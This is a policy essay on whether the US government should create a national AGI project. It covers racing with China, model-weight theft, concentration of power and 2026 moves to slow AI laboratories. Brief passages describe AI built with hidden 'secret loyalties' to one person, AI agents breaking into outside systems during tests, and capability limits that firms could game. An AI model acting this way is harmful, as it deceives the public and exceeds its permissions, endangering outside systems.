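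Controlling superintelligence is much further from being an engineering problem. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that scientists disagree about how hard it will be to make very capable systems behave as intended, and that the problem may not be solved within the next few years. In that case, extra money would speed up work on capabilities more than work on control. AI systems that do safety research might narrow the gap, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants any government project to plan to use them for this, but there is not yet a clear path to making it work.

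Levin and Maas expect that a clear roadmap to AGI would change how countries behave. Each government would realise that if it could sprint to AGI, so could its rival, and might start early to be safe. They think this would create a prisoner's dilemma even between countries that had never wanted AGI for conquest.

### Pooled computers and divided loyalties

A merger would also pool the companies' computing power. If four equal companies merged, the project would have four times as much as each had before. At Aschenbrenner's rate of tenfold growth a year, a fourfold increase equals about seven months of growth. This gain would come only once. It would be smaller if some of the chips still had to serve customers, and larger if the companies had been duplicating many of each other's experiments.

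Seven months is about China's average lag before 2026, so the gain could matter. But a merger that delayed research by seven months would cancel that gain. Hundreds of researchers would have to get security clearances, move to a new site and agree on which company's methods to keep. Some of the best researchers are foreign citizens, and some would refuse to work for the military.

The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that the government planned and scheduled work for the Manhattan and Apollo contractors but has no organisation that could do the same for AGI, and that most leading researchers work for a handful of companies. The Cairo Review warns that even with plenty of state computing power, a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind if its best people left and everyone else spent their time reporting to officials. The same could happen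 in the United States, where researchers can resign more easily.

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that officials would have to choose which technical approaches deserve support. In a market, many companies try and most fail, which settles that choice. He adds that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. He also predicts favouritism, because companies would compete for political influence instead of customers. His argument is stronger against a project that lasts for decades than against a three-year project with a known goal, for which the Manhattan Project is a counterexample.

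A government could keep some competition inside its own programme. The Manhattan Project tried several methods of enriching uranium at once, and in 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 list of research questions, includes the question of whether a national project would be a "single mega-project" or several projects under one authority. Several projects would preserve more ideas, but they would also bring back part of the domestic race and some of the duplicated work.

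### Theft

Security is the best reason for the government to be involved. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies might be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government can give that help to more than one company.

If each of four companies independently had a 20% chance of losing its best model to China, China would have a 59% chance of getting at least one. A merged project would be safer even if being the obvious target raised its risk to 30%. But if government help cut each company's risk to 5%, China's chance of getting at least one model would be about 19%, which is lower than the merged project's 30%. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how well each project is secured, not just on the number of projects.

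The example slightly overstates the security risk of having separate companies, because China would gain less from stealing the fourth-best model than the best one. It also understates the risk in another way, because companies often use similar software and suppliers, so a spy who gets into one may get into the others.

Forethought thinks a merged project would be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attempts, perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. Its size might also be a weakness, because a very large project would have more staff for spies to recruit and more buildings for them to enter. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep dangerous systems from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger reason to.

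According to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, the original Manhattan Project had its own counterintelligence network, which watched each site and its cleared workers and worked with the FBI. The Soviet Union got the bomb design anyway. AI would be harder to hide in one respect because, as CSIS notes, the field relies on mathematics and model designs that are already widely known. A secure site can protect weights and recent discoveries, but not this public knowledge, which is much of what China needs.

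### Buying without owning

Governments usually buy the technologies that win wars without owning the industries behind them. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but private companies developed and still supply most of these. The government's bomber programmes rely on a largely open industrial base and keep only certain parts and the final steps secret. A rival can buy a textbook on jet engines and still be unable to build the aircraft. The government controls an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons.

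If AGI is like electricity, a general input that users combine with other tools and their own information, the government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the laboratories. The comparison fit AI fairly well in 2024, because models needed a lot of extra software to do long tasks. It fits less well now that models can work for long periods as agents. Unlike a power station's plans, which would not give a thief a weapon, stolen weights would give a thief with enough chips most of a useful system.

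The comparison with ordinary military technology supports strict protection of weights and advanced chips, the parts a rival finds hardest to replace, but not state direction of everything else. If one finished system could design weapons, run cyberattacks and improve itself without much outside help, AGI would be more like the atomic bomb, and the argument for the government buying AGI from companies rather than owning it would be much weaker.

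Some people think a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both still make a profit. It also thinks the government could keep one company from getting too far ahead, for example by making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. That would spread power within the US, but it would also give spies more targets.

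### What China would see

Beijing would be unlikely to mistake a merged project for ordinary industrial policy. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats advanced AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will interpret every link between the laboratories and the government as part of an effort to contain China. Government help with companies' security sends a weaker signal, since companies would want to protect their models from theft even without a race.

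Forethought is unsure whether a merger would make the race with China more or less intense. A merger might lengthen the American lead and so leave time for a pause, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and might do it more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Forethought also shares Futerman's doubt that a government that had set out to beat China would be willing to pause.

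*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rejects a purely national project on the grounds that other states could see it as a threat to their security and sovereignty. It also rejects leaving development to private companies, on the grounds that they are too insecure and too prone to racing. It proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies instead. This might reassure Britain or Japan, but it would not include China. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines joint development by several governments, which would reassure China only if China could take part.

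### Who would hold the power at home

The strongest objection to a merger is that one organisation would control the most capable AI in the country and would be close to a government that already controls the armed forces and the police. This objection would apply even if the US had no rivalry with China.

Forethought describes several ways a single government project would concentrate power. Rival companies would no longer employ experts with both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also get far more of the president's attention than each of several companies would. At worst, someone could build "secret loyalties" into the AI, so that it seemed to serve the public but obeyed one person, and use it to seize power.

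Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) likewise argues that the greatest danger comes from whichever government has the most powerful AI, including the US government. It cites the Vietnam War as evidence that the United States is not always a force for good.

Leaving the companies alone doesn't solve this problem. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order the use of nuclear weapons on their own authority. A chief executive can likewise decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions, but voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. A 2026 article in Just Security argues that a government that refuses to regulate the laboratories it depends on leaves itself at their mercy. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that even without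 a merger, restricting the best models to approved users could leave power with a few officials and companies.

Careful design could limit the danger in a merged project. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should create one, proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block the training of new models. Senior managers and technical staff could each call an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed about safety could make their case anonymously through a representative. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, the government's system for intelligence alerts, which in its first year cut the time alerts took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

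These are good ideas, and a merged project without them would be reckless. But they would last only as long as the government wanted to keep them, because a president could replace a board or ignore it. Competition can constrain a company whatever its managers want, since a company that overcharges or hides a fault may lose customers. Forethought reports that it has seen no convincing account of what would make a project respect its limits once it had become extremely powerful.

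For this reason, its best guess, held with little confidence, is that a merger would do more harm than good. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that people cannot control at less than 10%, and they acknowledge that a higher figure could change this conclusion. They are more confident that the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project might only train and test the most powerful models, then let several companies adapt and sell slightly weaker versions. Or several companies might train their own models but need a public body's approval before making a much more capable one. Either arrangement would capture some of the benefit of a merger without giving one organisation full control.

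### How the answer changes with the game

If China is in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, it would race whether or not the US companies merged, though a merger might still provoke sabotage. The case for a merger then depends on how it changes the odds of winning and the danger of catastrophe. The earlier payoffs were 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −100 for catastrophe. Suppose the separate companies have a 5% chance of causing catastrophe and, if they avoid it, give the United States an 80% chance of winning. A merger that raised the chance of winning to 90% would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe stayed below about 6.8%. If a merger cut the chance of catastrophe to 4%, it would be worthwhile even if the chance of winning fell to 75%.

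On these numbers, an advocate who expects China to race regardless should care more about whether a merger makes the work safer than whether it makes it faster. Speed would matter more to an advocate who thinks losing would be nearly as bad as catastrophe.

In a stag hunt, the signal a merger sends may matter most, because a merged project could start a race that better security at separate companies would not. In chicken, a merged project could help convince China that the United States would not yield, because the project would be harder to abandon than a set of contracts, though it would also be easier to attack.

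Better security is useful in all four games. It protects a lead if the countries race, and it keeps dangerous systems away from thieves if they do not. The danger of concentrated power at home is also the same in all four games, since it does not depend on what China does.

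## How far has the US government moved towards such a project?

As of December 2026, the United States has no national AGI project. The government has bought AI from the leading companies, started a programme to use AI in science, taken shares in chipmakers and blacklisted one AI laboratory after a dispute over how the military could use its models. These steps give the government some power over the companies, but it has not used that power to direct the development of AGI.

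### What became of the 2024 recommendation

The US-China commission (USCC) can only advise. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken says that it usually holds six hearings a year, publishes its annual report and talks regularly with the executive branch. Either Congress or the administration could therefore have acted on its call for a Manhattan Project.

Congress has not created the programme. The closest it has come is a section of the defence authorisation act for 2026 that required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee is meant to study where the technology is going and how the armed forces should adopt and control it, not to build it.

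The commission itself turned to other priorities within a year. None of the ten most important recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly proposes an AGI programme. But one of the ten is classified and concerns "advanced technology competition" between the United States and China, so the public cannot rule out that it deals with AGI.

The commission applied the reasoning of 2024 to quantum computers. It proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, covering code-breaking, drug discovery and materials. It warned that being first could have irreversible consequences, and it "presumes" that China is racing and probably hiding its best work. This is premise 3 with a different technology, stated more candidly than in 2024 because the commission makes clear that it is assuming a Chinese race, not reporting one. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum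 tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes the initiative as a way to stay ahead in both quantum technology and AI, but the measures under that goal are all for quantum.

In its 2025 report, the commission also recommends a government-owned, contractor-run factory to make drones and other unmanned vehicles, an arrangement much like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge in the 1940s. So the commission was willing to recommend a Manhattan Project arrangement when it thought one was necessary, but in 2024 it had asked only for contracts with AI companies.

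USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November 2026. Schriver was by then the commission's chair, and Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI recommendation, was its vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI programme. The AI proposals it describes are about Chinese models and chip exports. Chinese open-weight models would need independent security checks and time-limited permits before being used in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales did not use manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

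The chip proposal has much the same purpose as the DX rating the commission wanted in 2024, but it would hold back Chinese orders instead of moving American ones forward.

The commission has also changed how it describes the contest. In 2024 it recommended "racing to" AGI, but in a 2026 USCC press release it said that the two countries were "pursuing fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". Congress seems to be moving the same way. In a joint report dated 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on cheap Chinese models, and that the United States had no open-weight model competitive on price and performance. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The foreword compares the problem to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks before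 Congress paid to remove it. The committee is describing a contest for customers, which a secret laboratory would do little to win.

### Contracts and priority ratings

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), large American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, over 500 times as much. The Pentagon was buying tools for its own work, and contracts of that size give it little say over what the companies build next.

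The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government stronger powers, including the priority ratings the commission wanted to use. A company with a DX-rated order puts the same rating on its own orders for parts. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders if the buyer will pay their normal price. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a DX rating to a type of armoured truck that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs, which moved its makers up the queue for steel and tyres.

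Suppose a factory can make 100 electrical transformers a year. It has military orders for 50, which carry the lower rating, and commercial orders for another 100, of which 40 are for AI data centres. Filling the military orders first leaves 50 transformers for commercial customers. If the factory divides these in proportion to orders, the data centres get 20. If the data centres' orders had a DX rating, they would get all 40. The armed forces would still get their 50, but other commercial customers, such as hospitals and power companies, would get 10 instead of 30.

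A rating therefore speeds up AI only by delaying other customers' orders, because the factory still makes 100 transformers. It helps less with chips than with electrical equipment, because Taiwan makes most advanced chips and the Act does not bind factories there. The administration does not appear to have given AI supplies a DX rating.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Act might turn several private AI efforts into one public project. The president can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and can control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. If a president used the second power to reserve most of the country's AI chips for a government project, no one else would have enough computing power to train a leading model, though the AI companies would keep their owners.

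She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Act lets the president control the general distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet that test, but judges may be wary of a president who takes over an industry with weak legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, even during the Korean War.

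So far the Act has had only a small role in AI. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order never required companies to run particular tests.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the government programme publicised most like a Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, which inherited the laboratories that built the atomic bomb, runs it.

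The mission connects the department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one system. Researchers are meant to use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that can plan experiments and test hypotheses. The order gave the department 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

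This public programme has a director and a timetable, but it aims to use AI in science and leaves companies to race to build the most capable general models. It would be useful in any of the four games, since better research on fusion or materials is worth having whatever China does. It could also grow into something larger, because the department already has secure sites, cleared staff and experience of running big machines. A government that wanted its own AGI laboratory would probably begin with the department. In 2025 it also chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private companies to build data centres on.

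### Shares in companies

The government has become much more willing to own parts of private companies. The Congressional Research Service lists Commerce Department investments of $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies, $874 million in seven semiconductor companies and $150 million in xLight, which makes lasers for chip production. That comes to about $12 billion, and none of it is in a leading AI laboratory.

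How much control a share gives the government depends on its terms. The Intel deal gave the government about a tenth of the company but no seat on the board. A "golden share" can give more control for much less money. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it, and that share carries a veto over some major decisions. A golden share in an AI laboratory could let officials block the release of a model or the sale of the company, but the veto would not let them tell researchers what to build.

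Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with AI companies, but the White House had published no details by July 2026. A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, goes much further and comes close to nationalisation. It would make certain AI companies give half their equity, with voting rights and board seats, to a public fund that would pay money out to the public as it grew. The bill's purpose is to share the wealth that AI creates, so its supporters could want it even if the US had no rivalry with China. The companies or their shareholders would probably challenge it in court, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they might do so on constitutional grounds.

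Some executives have talked about nationalisation too. In March 2026 Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology companies that if they eliminated office jobs and also refused to help the military, the government would nationalise their technology. A few days earlier, Sam Altman had said while answering questions on social media that he had thought about the possibility, but that it did not seem very likely on the current course. Both men were guessing what a future government might do, and neither remark shows that officials had a plan. Karp was also scolding his competitors, and his company sells software to the Pentagon.

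### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has used its power most forcefully against Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its conditions. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

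The Pentagon chose a designation meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. The designation keeps Anthropic out of defence work and pressures other defence contractors to stop using Claude.

In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

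The majority's reasoning could apply to other companies, because every developer can influence its own models. If that reasoning survives, a laboratory that sets conditions on military use will know it may lose the government's business and perhaps that of many contractors. The government would then have considerable influence over how laboratories let the military use AI, without owning any of them. But a blacklist can't make Anthropic train a particular model or merge with a rival, and it distances the government from a leading laboratory that a national project would bring in.

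The episode suggests that the US government is not sprinting to AGI, just as China's limits on chip imports suggest that China's government is not. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to turn away one of its strongest laboratories over two conditions, or to allow sales of advanced chips to China. Yet Nvidia and AMD reportedly obtained permission for such exports by agreeing to share the revenue with the government. Officials could answer that the armed forces need suppliers that won't refuse an order in wartime, and that other laboratories are nearly as good. That answer is reasonable, but it fits a government choosing between suppliers, rather than one that believes a few months could decide the race.

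### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its name, the "Super Intelligence Force", sounds like the project Aschenbrenner predicted. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies a few days earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force is meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

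Nothing in Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force suggests that it will build AI. He said it would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). A secret weapons programme would not normally begin by consulting such groups. "Super Intelligence" in the force's name refers only to AI in general, as it does in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China.

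The choice of Clayton may matter more than the task force's name. His office oversees the intelligence agencies, which know the most about Chinese spying on American laboratories. If the task force became permanent, protecting model weights would be a natural job for it.

### Slowing the companies without owning them

The most active debate of 2026 was about how to slow down private laboratories. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research. The letter seems to assume a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma such tools would not be enough without penalties.

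*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction, and companies admitted that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Amodei called for slower development. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in promising to slow down and paused the training of its most capable models. On 29 September the heads of the leading companies signed a safety accord with Trump, who two weeks earlier had called warnings about AI a "hoax".

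The accord is voluntary. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly. Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. OpenAI still released a new model in November, so its pause did not mean progress stopped.

OpenAI's promise came after Anthropic's, which fits a stag hunt but also a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Companies may also promise restraint simply because they expect a law and want to influence it.

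Amodei published a more detailed plan in November. Under it, Congress would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei does not want a general pause.

The plan treats the race among American companies as a prisoner's dilemma, so it relies on a law. For the race with China, it relies more on the American lead. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months and stopped all work on the next one during each 90-day wait, two waits would set it back about six months. That would erase a four-month lead if China did not slow down. The real delay should be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. China would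 also have fewer new American models to copy. Still, the plan is much easier to defend if export controls hold or China agrees to something similar.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

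That sounds like the preference of a player in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would share it, since nearly everyone would choose no superintelligence over certain loss of control. The answer depends on how large a *chance* of losing control the two men would accept to come first. The proposal is more like a stag hunt because it depends on the laboratories agreeing with one another, without a strong outside enforcer.

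Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A few days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A faulty measure would matter less if every company wanted the limits to work, but a company that wanted to cheat could pass the test and race anyway.

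David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that keep new competitors out. On this view, the leading companies may face no dilemma for the government to solve, because they would profit from restraint at everyone else's expense. The suspicion is fair, since companies trapped in a prisoner's dilemma and companies forming a cartel would both ask for a rule that binds them all. The details of the rule are better evidence. Costs that a small company could not afford would support Sacks's view, while a wait that applied only to the most powerful models would mainly affect the leaders. His objection also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a safety rule that the public needs.

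Congress has not yet chosen between these positions. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, arguing that the danger is too urgent for the usual process.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The end of 2028 is two years away, so he may yet be right, but some parts of his forecast have so far been much more accurate than others.

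| What he expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | The commission recommended one in 2024 and has not publicly pressed the idea since |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power | Private companies are paying, and forecasters expect about $7.5 trillion of additional AI investment worldwide from 2026 to 2030 |
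| The leading laboratories merge | They still compete, and one is in court against the Pentagon |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | The government has announced no such move |

He was right that the sums would be enormous, but investors are supplying them, so the government has lost one of its easiest ways to take charge.

His political forecast has been less accurate. He expected officials to respond to alarming AI by building a national project. Officials did become alarmed in September 2026, but they responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. The heads of the laboratories asked for rules to slow them down, and few people in power were asking for a merger.

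A shock could quickly move the government closer to a national project. The United States had studied atomic weapons for more than two years before it entered the war, and within a year of Pearl Harbor the Army was building towns for the Manhattan Project. If China stole a leading model or suddenly moved ahead, a president could use the Defense Production Act within weeks, before courts ruled on whether that use was legal. Without such a shock, a merged national laboratory looks unlikely by the end of 2028.

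Aschenbrenner also allowed for a looser arrangement that is easier to imagine, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block a training run. This would be regulation, because companies would still choose and pay for their own work. But officials who could decide when each model may be trained would already control much of the schedule. A later president who wanted to race could use the same powers to favour one company or hurry them all.
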